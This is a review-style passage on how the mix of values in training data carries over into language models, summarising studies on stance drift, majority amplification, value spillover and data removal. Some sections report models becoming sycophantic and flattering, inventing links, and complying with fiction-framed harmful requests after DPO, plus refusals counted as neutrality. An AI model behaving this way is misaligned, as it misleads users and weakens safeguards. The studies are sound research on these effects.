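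These questions have no right answer, since the examples support both predictions equally. Someone who has always picked the formal tool may well pick it again. In a validation study, people predicted the choice that matched the user's value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, which makes the task much easier. It is more worrying that the models still mostly followed the style when they were given explicit instructions on what to look for. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble inferring which value explains a series of choices.

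The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also old by current standards, and newer ones may do better. Real preference data rarely link a value and a style perfectly.

Most importantly, the benchmark tests learning from examples in a prompt, without any training on the preferences. It suggests which explanation a finished model tends to pick when the evidence is ambiguous, but a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs could behave differently. In either case, developers can reduce the ambiguity by including pairs that separate the value from the style, such as a kind, informal answer next to a cold, formal one.

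## How the mix in the data carries over into the model

Value audits matter mainly because of the hypothesis that a model trained on few examples of a value will be weaker on that value. "Weaker" could mean that the model expresses the value less often, for instance by answering a question about a rent increase without mentioning the tenant's rights. It could also mean that the model handles the value badly when it does come up, for instance by getting those rights wrong. A model could bring up fairness in every answer and still reason poorly about it.

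Obi and colleagues qualify the hypothesis by accepting that a numerical imbalance need not make a model perform badly. Another reason for doubt is that fine-tuning adds only a little data to what a model saw in pretraining, so the model may have learned a great deal about rights that is missing from its fine-tuning examples. Models also generalise, so examples about one topic can change answers about another.

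### Opinions after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' positions on contested topics during training. They removed the purely factual questions from PRISM and kept 550, spread evenly over eleven topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular intervals they saved a copy of the model and had it answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives three probabilities per topic that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

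Bhatia and colleagues report two measures for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability over a stage of training. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability nears its highest or lowest point.

The table compares the two SFT datasets. The last two rows give drift magnitudes for immigration in Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta.

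| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Main stance of the examples close to the test questions | Neutral (72%) | Supportive (67%) |
| Change in neutral answers | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| Change in supportive answers | Not stated | +0.15 |

The neutral share came close to its peak after only 9% of training on WildChat. Each of the two datasets moved the model towards its own most common stance, which is good evidence that something in the mix carries over.

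It is less clear what carries over from WildChat's neutral examples. Of the 500 that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that often declined to take sides. A model trained on them may therefore have learned to decline, which would make it look neutral on almost any topic.

Alpaca is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis. It has the same 52,002 instructions as the version in the 2024 audit, though with answers from an older model, and the audit's classifier put only 0.17% of that version under Justice/Rights. Even if the classifier missed a lot, the dataset can't have contained many examples about immigrants' rights, yet the model trained on it became more supportive of immigration. Bhatia and colleagues point out that machine-written instruction data tend to make models agreeable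 in general. If that explains the change, a model can pick up a position from unrelated examples, and counting the relevant ones would not have predicted the change.

Comparing two whole datasets also can't show which difference between them caused a result. WildChat is more than five times larger than Alpaca, and its requests come from real users.

### Preference pairs with a small and a large value gap

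Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or hh-rlhf. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO, but it does not compare the model with its starting point, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

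They describe the resulting drift as "minimal to no", which seems too strong for their own figures. These are the changes in neutral answers after training on UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Every method made the answers less neutral on all three topics. The largest single change was a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action under SimPO, not far below the 0.38 treated as a large shift during SFT. Still, ordinary preference data usually move stances less than SFT does.

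Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the cause was the small value gap in these datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers seldom take different positions. To test this, they created pairs with a wide gap by having a language model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other.

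The table shows how much the favoured stance gained, averaged over the eleven topics from the published results. Both models had first gone through SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, support chosen | Llama 3 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen3 4B, support chosen | Qwen3 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

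When the gap is wide, DPO can change a model's stances a lot. But the same pairs barely changed them under PPO, so an auditor cannot predict from the data alone how much a model will change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they saw larger shifts when they reduced that penalty.

They also conclude that DPO strengthens positions the model already leans towards and only partly overcomes the others. Qwen3 fits that description, but on average Llama 3 does not, since it moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. However, a model that already supports something has less room to support it more.

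PPO's stability may not hold generally either. The published results include PPO shifts of up to 0.54 for models that started from Alpaca instead of WildChat. But those results list identical magnitudes for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so at least one set is presumably a mistake.

### How models exaggerate a majority

Liu and colleagues ran a tighter experiment that varied only the proportion of opinions. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

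Training used half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and left out the rest. For political party, that meant 100 training questions and 2,500 examples. In a 70% mix, 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' majority answer and 30% gave the Republicans'.

To score a trained model, Liu and colleagues count the questions on which its answer matches the majority of the first group (n₁) or the second (n₂), ignoring answers that match neither:

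agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

If p is the first group's share of the training data, the amplification score is

agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

A positive score means the model leans further towards the larger group than the data do. Suppose a model trained on the 70% mix gives the Democrats' answer to 88 questions, the Republicans' answer to 10 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement is 88/98, or 0.90, and its amplification is 0.20.

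They trained three base models along five paths. All five started with SFT, and some added DPO, GRPO or both. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above their average. The table averages the published amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out |
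|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

The highest possible average on this scale is +25, and a model that ignored the mix and always split its answers evenly would score −25. The models had learned which side to favor and applied this to the questions left out of training, where their score of −5 put them about four fifths of the way from an even split to the mix in the data.

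After SFT, the average lean on new questions matched the data almost exactly for party but moved only about halfway toward it for education. Perhaps partisan opinions are more strongly correlated across issues, so a model trained on Democrats' views about guns can predict their views about taxes.

Some of the exaggeration may come from the scoring, which counts only each model's most likely answer. If a model learned a 70% mix perfectly and gave the Democrats' answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, that answer would always be its most likely one, so its agreement would be 1.0.

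Liu and colleagues were aware of this and repeated the analysis with full probabilities, measuring whether a model's were closer to one group's actual survey answers or the other's. Amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. This second score has a similar weakness, because the two groups often answer alike. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 is above the Democrats' 55%, and therefore closer to them than to the Republicans, so it scores 1.0 again even though it reproduces the training mix exactly.

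The models' confidence is more informative. After SFT on an evenly mixed dataset, they spread their probability over several options. After a further round of DPO on an even mix, they were much more confident, so DPO seems to have turned an even split in the data into a definite answer on many questions. For SFT, the exaggeration may come mostly from taking only the top answer. This still matters because a developer can set a model to give its most likely answer, and users would then hardly ever see the minority view.

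The models exaggerated less when they were trained to reason first, using SFT and DPO examples that included a short argument for each answer. Their lean on new questions also weakened. Adding general training data to the opinion questions did not remove the exaggeration, which suggests that it could also occur in a dataset where opinions are only a small part.

### Balanced data can leave a model unbalanced

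A developer might try to correct a model that has already learned to favour one side by training it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 after a first round of SFT.

After a second round of SFT, each of the eleven copies reached an even split when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting point. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and correcting an extreme copy required a clear majority of answers from the other side. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the eleven did not reach an even split under any mix, compared with five for Qwen3 and eight for OLMo 2.

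The training path with the least amplification, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, was thus also the hardest to correct. An auditor can therefore infer little about the finished model from a balanced preference dataset without also knowing what the model had learned before training on it.

Earlier training can affect how a model responds to an instruction even when its usual answers no longer show that training. The researchers took models whose agreement scores were all in the same neutral range and added an instruction to disregard the question and pick the other group's answer. In models that had been neutral after both rounds of training, this flipped 58% of the answers that could flip. In models that had first favoured one party and later become neutral, it flipped 5% to 7%.

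The most worrying result for auditors concerns distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from a test of general knowledge, common sense or school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models trained on a Democratic-leaning model's answers agreed with Democrats more than those trained on a Republican-leaning model's answers, even though the training data contained no questions about opinions. The same happened for education and religion. An auditor using the seven categories would presumably label nearly all of this data Wisdom/Knowledge or Information Seeking, so counting the labels could not reveal the original models' leanings.

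### Predicting value changes in Olmo 3

An audit would be more useful if it could predict a model's values before training. Sun, Conmy and Engels attempt this in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruction model, whose training data are public. They gave the model requests in which two values conflicted, judged which value each answer favoured, and used the results to rank the values at each stage of training. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell during direct preference optimization (DPO).

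For the DPO stage, they tried to predict which values would rise and which would fall. They ran the chosen and rejected answers of each pair through the model and subtracted the rejected answer's internal activations from the chosen answer's. The difference represents what the pair rewards. They also used example answers that favour or oppose each value to find a direction for that value in the same space. For example, if the differences point on average along the direction for "honesty", the method predicts that honesty will gain relative to other values.

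The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the method ranked all the values correctly and 0 means no relation. This is a strong result for a method that needs no training run, though it predicts only the order of the changes, not their size.

Sun and colleagues interpret the correlation cautiously because most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests. A model that refuses a request for a pirated film, for example, appears to value intellectual property more than one that complies. If a model starts to comply more often, it will seem to lose many such values at once, and a method that detects only the drop in refusals will predict most of the ranking correctly. Bhatia and colleagues' neutral answers may have the same problem, since most of the neutral examples in WildChat were also refusals.

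The researchers also trained the Olmo model on the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, where the chosen answers are generally safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, probably because even the chosen answers were less safe than what it would have written itself. An audit of preference pairs can only compare chosen answers with rejected ones, so it would have wrongly suggested that this training would make the model safer.

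### Competing opinions and scarce topics

None of these three studies varies how much of a dataset concerns justice, well-being or any other category of value. Bhatia and colleagues compare whole datasets or switch which of two machine-written answers is marked as chosen. Liu and colleagues change the answers to a fixed set of questions, and Sun and colleagues look at how a model's values change when it trains on a given dataset.

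This difference matters because opinions on the same question can conflict, whereas an exchange about flu clinics does not contradict one about eviction. If 70% of examples answer a question one way and 30% the other, the majority answer has an advantage. A dataset with 3% of its exchanges on justice may give a model too little practice with the topic, but there is no obvious reason why the other 97% should make the model give justice less weight. Liu and colleagues' amplification scores therefore can't be applied to the shares in the 2024 audit.

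Researchers could test this hypothesis directly with a simple experiment. They could train copies of one base model on the same general data plus 100, 1,000 or 10,000 varied exchanges about people's rights, and then ask each copy new questions about rights. Repeating the runs with twice as much general data would show whether the number of examples matters or their share of the data. Researchers would also need to score how often the model raises rights and how well it reasons about them, since the hypothesis covers both.

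*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on 594 short descriptions of how a person might act on one of Schwartz's ten values. The purpose is to move the model towards a target value and see whether the change extends beyond survey questions. The study was not designed to show how much of each value a mixed dataset needs.

Some evidence about utility and prosocial values comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They use a psychological model of politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it one star out of five, and the baker asks how it tasted. Calling it terrible would be informative, and praising it would be kind. People who want to be both tend to say something like "not amazing". The psychological model treats the value of a remark as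 a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × the impression the speaker wants to give

The researchers estimated three weights, including one on informativeness and one on kindness, from a language model's choices among eight possible remarks. They fine-tuned one Llama and one Qwen model separately on UltraFeedback and on hh-rlhf. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informativeness in both models, and hh-rlhf led to a higher weight on kindness.

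That result fits the datasets' aims, and hh-rlhf also had the largest share outside the utility categories in the 2024 audit. But that audit did not cover UltraFeedback, and the two datasets differ in other ways besides their mix of values, including who judged the answers. The choice of starting model also appeared to matter more than the choice of dataset. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the Llama and Qwen models still had different profiles at the end.

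### Values from pretraining

Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains part of the difference between Llama and Qwen. Their experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later stages, because both models had learned to follow instructions before the researchers began. Tice and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, since they pretrained their models from scratch and varied one kind of content, text about AI systems. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any later training.

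| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The amount of text added or removed poorly predicts the size of these effects. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and removing that text lowered the first figure by 14 points. Adding documents on well-behaved AI, equal to 1% of the data, lowered it by 36 points. The added documents were unusually relevant, averaging about 2,800 for each question in the first column, whereas the filter removed a wide range of text, from science fiction to technical papers.

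The documents on misaligned AI had a small effect at first, but after SFT and DPO, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to target bad behaviour. If so, a larger share of a behaviour in the pretraining data can lead to less of it in the finished model.

Timing matters as well. Adding the documents on well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of base-model training achieved most of the benefit. A count over the whole corpus would weight documents from the first and last weeks of training equally.

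Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing how the amount of a certain kind of content affects a model, but it concerns how AI systems behave, not human values in general. It also compares only two amounts of each kind of added document, none and about 1%, so it cannot show whether 0.1% would have been enough.

Christian and colleagues look at human values more directly, though without control over the pretraining text. They had ten reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts about the best or worst of things. For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The researchers describe both differences as medium-sized. Among moral words, the Llama-based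 models favoured authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the split at earlier stages of training. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma each gave higher probabilities to the same kinds of words as the reward models built on them, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained. When they trained new reward models on identical preference data with identical settings, the difference between the two families was "surprisingly durable".

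So at least some differences in values exist before anyone collects a preference pair. It is unclear whether they come from the share of text about love or freedom, because Meta and Google have not released these models' pretraining text. The models also differ in size, design and training settings, any of which could contribute.

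## What happens when the mix is changed on purpose

Researchers have tried adding examples of values that an audit found to be scarce in a dataset, and removing examples of behaviour they did not want. Both can change a model, but the number of examples added or removed poorly predicts how much the model changes, and other values usually change too.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) made an early attempt at this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive topics, including health, injustice and relationships, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model was supposed to treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards for either.

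They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions concerned topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy, and the researchers edited those answers where needed to fit their positions.

After fine-tuning on the answers, GPT-3 models of eight sizes were asked 40 new questions, all on the sensitive topics. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position. The fine-tuned models did significantly better on every topic, and the largest models improved most. Fine-tuning had little effect on the largest model's abilities. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's on 12 of 18 tests and never moved by more than three.

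Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the models had generalised well beyond the examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models drew on similar text from pretraining. If so, the method may work badly for cultures that pretraining text barely covers.

The values in the 80 answers may not have caused the whole improvement. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This reduced toxic language less than the 80 answers did, so good prose alone was not enough. But the passages were not answers to questions, and GPT-3 was then a base model, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer like a careful assistant, whatever the subject. Eighty well-written answers about cooking and software would have been a better control.

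The fine-tuning also introduced new associations. When the largest original model described Muslims, the top descriptive word was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism. After fine-tuning, the top word was "Heterosexual".

### Training and prompting for one value at a time

Most models in use today have already been through SFT and preference optimisation, which seems to make them harder to change with a small dataset. Arora and colleagues used DPO to train eight models from three families on each of the fifteen values they had extracted from preference data. They also tried using the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell each model to express the value.

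To test the models, they requested 6,360 pieces of writing on 212 political issues, such as an essay on regulating cryptocurrency or a rap about fascism. They then used Mistral-Instruct to label the values in each piece. The table shows how often the target value appeared, averaged over the fifteen values and the models in each row.

| Models | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
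| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five models already tuned with SFT or more | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

For the tuned models, a short instruction raised the figure by about 32 points, while training raised it by 1.4. The training was fairly light, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and a few of the values had very little data. Still, a developer who wants a tuned model to express a value more would get a much larger effect from a prompt than from training on this kind of data.

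The base models ignored the prompt until they had some training. They probably learned to follow the instruction as well as to express the value, so the 24% does not measure the effect of the value data alone.

Some values were much easier to instill than others. The next table covers models that had both the training and the prompt. The parameter β controls how strongly DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, so a lower β lets training change the model more.

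| Value | Training pairs | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 69% | 71% | 57% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 82% | 47% | 39% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Violence | 637 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Arora and colleagues point to the contrast between justice and curiosity. At the usual setting of 0.1, justice appeared in half of the texts and curiosity in only 14%, although curiosity had over four times as many pairs. (Their text puts the curiosity pairs at "over 150k", but the counts of chosen and rejected answers add up to 15,758, so the larger figure is presumably a slip.)

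Still, the amount of data mattered somewhat. Across all fifteen values, the rank correlation between the number of pairs and the share of texts is about 0.5.

The justice result is also weaker evidence of training's effect than it seems. Justice comes up naturally in writing about political issues, and the prompt asked for it by name. Its share stayed at about 50% even when a high β kept the model close to its starting point, so the topics and the prompt probably explain most of that share. Creativity is better evidence that the data matter, because its share rose from 10% to 51% as a lower β let training change the model more.

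### Warmth, refusals and other side effects

Each of the fifteen values made the models more validating, meaning they affirmed the user's opinions and feelings more often. Even values such as legality and privacy, which have no obvious connection to flattery, had this effect.

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more of them than before, and models trained for violence or deception refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals the most, even more than training for violence. These tests again combined training with a prompt, so we can't tell from them which of the two was responsible. A prompt that demands creativity might be enough by itself to make a model comply with a dangerous request.

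Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had a less reassuring result in *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy* (2026). According to Arora and colleagues, Ibrahim's team had GPT-4 rewrite existing answers in a warmer, more empathetic tone, then fine-tuned several models on the rewritten answers. The models became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* adds that such models were more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice.

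Arora and colleagues think their own models kept their accuracy because the training pairs came from datasets built to improve answers, not from rewritten text. A simpler explanation is that the training changed the models very little. Either way, a developer who finds little empathy in a dataset should be wary of adding a large batch of warm answers. An overly warm model may congratulate a user who says they feel better and have stopped their antibiotics early.

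### How training on one value changes others

The most systematic study of such side effects is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. The researchers trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They then measured each trained model on 66 values, including the 17 for which they found too few public preference pairs. They ran the experiment twice, once with DPO on public pairs and once with SFT on synthetic conversations.

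To measure a value, they used scenarios in which two values call for different actions, 11,188 in all. In one, a gardener demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, so a clear answer competes with an honest admission of uncertainty. Let a be how well the model follows a value on average before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ how well it follows that value afterwards. The generalisation score is

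G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if a′ is at least a
G = (a′ − a) / a, if a′ is lower

Suppose training on kindness raises a model's score for honesty from 0.60 to 0.70. It could have gained at most 0.40, so G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the honesty score instead falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, so G is −0.25. G always lies between −1 and 1.

Training on a value improved that value by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the model and method. For Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, the average improvement was 0.33, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. In the worst case, a value fell by 0.79.

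Some of these losses result from the design of the test. When two values compete in every scenario, a model usually cannot favor one more often without favoring the other less often. The scores therefore measure changes in the model's priorities, not changes in how well it reasons about either value.

The researchers then tried to predict the spillover before training. Like Sun and colleagues, they used example answers for and against each value to find that value's direction in the model's activations. The closer two values' directions were, the more training on one tended to raise the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the spillover, with a correlation of 0.05.

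With a correlation of 0.45, a developer can use similarity to identify likely side effects, but still needs to test for them. Even a perfect similarity measure could only reach about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while spillover is not. For example, training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

The pattern of spillover was similar across models. With the same training method, the results for any two models correlated at 0.87 or higher, but between DPO and SFT the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69. So the way a value is trained appears to matter more than which model is trained, though the two methods also used different data.

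An auditor who only counts the examples of each value in a dataset would miss two effects. A model can learn a scarce value through examples of other values. For instance, a dataset with hardly any conversations about suicidal users might still improve a model's response to them if it has many about noticing distress. A model can also get worse at a well-covered value when a developer adds examples of something else.

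### Categories that do not behave as groups

The low correlation for written descriptions is bad news for value taxonomies, since people usually group values by meaning. To find a better grouping, the same researchers took 266 of the narrower value clusters that Huang and colleagues had extracted from conversations with Claude. They sorted them by the similarity of their directions inside an Olmo model, which gave four groups:

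- attunement: healthy relationships and users' emotional growth
- rigour: careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well
- stewardship: the long-term welfare of society and the interests of third parties
- integrity: professional norms and intellectual honesty

They checked whether values in the same group had similar spillover in the training experiments, and compared each grouping with random groups of the same sizes. Their own grouping was 2.6 standard deviations better than random. The grouping by Huang and colleagues, which relies on the wording of the values, was only 0.95 standard deviations better. A third taxonomy, in which a language model assigns values to 16 categories drawn from theories of human values, was 1.6 standard deviations better.

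Adding examples to a category may not improve a model on every value the category contains, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rebalance a dataset by category. Justice/Rights in the 2024 audit covers animal rights, inclusion, autonomy and much else. If a developer adds a thousand examples about animal cruelty, the category's share will rise, but the model may be no better at answering a question about wheelchair access. This does not make Huang and colleagues' taxonomy wrong as a description, because they never intended their groups to predict training effects.

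Nobody has run this test on the seven categories. The 66 values are mostly about how an assistant behaves, such as avoiding padding or admitting mistakes, but values like justice might generalise more evenly.

Similarity between values may also affect how reliably a model follows them. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted into a conversation a reply that violated one of the trained values, and let the model continue. Models whose six values had more similar directions returned to following them more often (rank correlation 0.43). This is modest evidence, from one model, that adding many unrelated values at once is less effective than adding a few related ones.

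### Removing examples

A developer could instead try to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting the examples that teach it. Rosser and Lee tested this on a small scale and were surprised that it mostly failed. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its SFT data, then chose seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers, presenting both sides, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

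For each behaviour, the researchers used several methods to find the examples most likely to cause it. Some methods relied on the model's activations or gradients, and one used a language model to score every example. The researchers removed the top 10% or 25%, trained again, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reduced clearly more than random removal did.

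Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference to the user, so it might have left some of the obvious examples in place. That would not explain the result for bold formatting, where Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data and the model used bold just as often.

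The same methods worked in a test where the cause was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
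| Gradients | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Trained classifier | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

Even here, the number of bad examples does not fully predict how often the model misbehaves. The activation method left more bad examples than the gradient method did, but the resulting model misbehaved half as often.

Rosser and Lee suspect that removal failed for the ordinary behaviours because the model had already learned them during midtraining, which included conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning would then only have switched the model into the role of an assistant, bringing all the habits of that role with it. In support of this, they found that training only on coding problems also produced liberal answers and both-sides framing. It did not produce refusal, which fits with refusal being the one behaviour they could remove.

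The setup was rough, and the fine-tuned model gave usable answers only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Noise could easily have hidden weak effects. Removing examples worked somewhat better when training started from a version without midtraining. Still, the result is a serious reason not to assume that a model's habit comes from the training examples that display it.

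A few dozen good answers may have worked on GPT-3 partly because they switched the base model into a role it had already learned in pretraining, so they did not have to teach each value separately.

### Tracing faults to preference pairs

The interpretability company Goodfire has had more success with preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran the chosen and rejected answers from Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, through a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that were more active in one set than in the other, and predicted that DPO would strengthen those more active in the chosen answers and weaken those more active in the rejected ones.

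The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes for concepts that matter across the whole dataset, but 58% for concepts tied to one kind of prompt. Such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so changes in a value as scarce as justice would probably also be harder to predict. The researchers tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci itself, which is easier than predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar requests.

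The most important finding was that DPO on Dolci made models more willing to carry out harmful requests, even as it improved their general ability. This is consistent with the fall in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues observed in Olmo. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces the problem partly to pairs that present a harmful request as fiction. In one pair, a rogue AI in a fictional world has to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) confirms the problem in its own dataset and points out that Goodfire could find these pairs because Dolci is public.

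Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. The one that worked best left the data alone and changed the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s is how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If answers were chosen partly because they comply with harmful requests, the subtraction removes the reward for complying. Reversing the sign strengthens a concept instead. On models with up to 70 billion parameters, this method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping much of the gain in ability.

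The researchers also planted traits in the data to test their methods on a known cause. After they rewrote 5% of the examples to mention goblins, the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to one set of test questions, roughly ten times the trait's share of the data. The repairs greatly reduced this.

Behaviours tied to particular prompts were much harder to repair. After DPO, the model invented web links when users asked about sensitive subjects, praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, and wrote questionable fan fiction. The repairs reduced these behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction behaviour still grew after the researchers deleted the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data, the kind of earlier source that Rosser and Lee suspected.

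The two teams' results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Both teams could change refusal, where the data contain a clear signal, but had trouble changing habits that the model could have picked up elsewhere. A preference pair also makes the cause easier to find than an SFT example does, because it places the wanted and unwanted answers side by side.

Goodfire sells the tool behind this work, so independent replication would be valuable, especially of the claim that developers can predict side effects before training.

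### Should developers rebalance?

The best argument for rebalancing is that the existing mix reflects which questions contractors happened to ask and what a few companies wanted from their products, so it has no special authority. Solaiman and Dennison make a similar point about injustice: "lack of a position is still a position." A developer who leaves a dataset with eight exchanges about justice has also made a choice, even if nobody discussed it.

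Rebalancing can also be cheap, since eighty answers cost very little compared with training a model. A few examples could prevent the most harm if they cover rare but serious situations.

However, someone has to decide what the new examples should say. Solaiman and Dennison relied on American law and international human rights, and acknowledge that their positions reflect one cultural perspective. Their position on health opposed unconventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. Many doctors would agree, but communities that rely on such medicine had no say in it. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the human involvement in this process, but stresses that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all affect the result, and that the work takes a lot of labour, time and money. Repeating the process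 for many cultures would multiply all three.

Side effects are a stronger objection, because they apply even when everyone agrees on the goal. Increasing empathy can also increase flattery, increasing creativity can weaken safeguards, and a value nobody was monitoring can decline sharply.

A prompt requires no retraining and is easy to withdraw if something goes wrong. But it works only on models that already follow instructions, and Arora and colleagues found that prompting for one value reduced the number of different values a model expressed, while training did not. A developer who wants a model to handle rights well when they come up, without mentioning them where they are irrelevant, may still need better training data.

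The case for adjusting a dataset until each category reaches a target share seems weak. The easiest way to raise the share for justice would be to add text that mentions it, and a model trained on that text could learn to lecture people about justice when they asked about something else. It is much easier to defend adding examples to fix a known fault in the model's answers.

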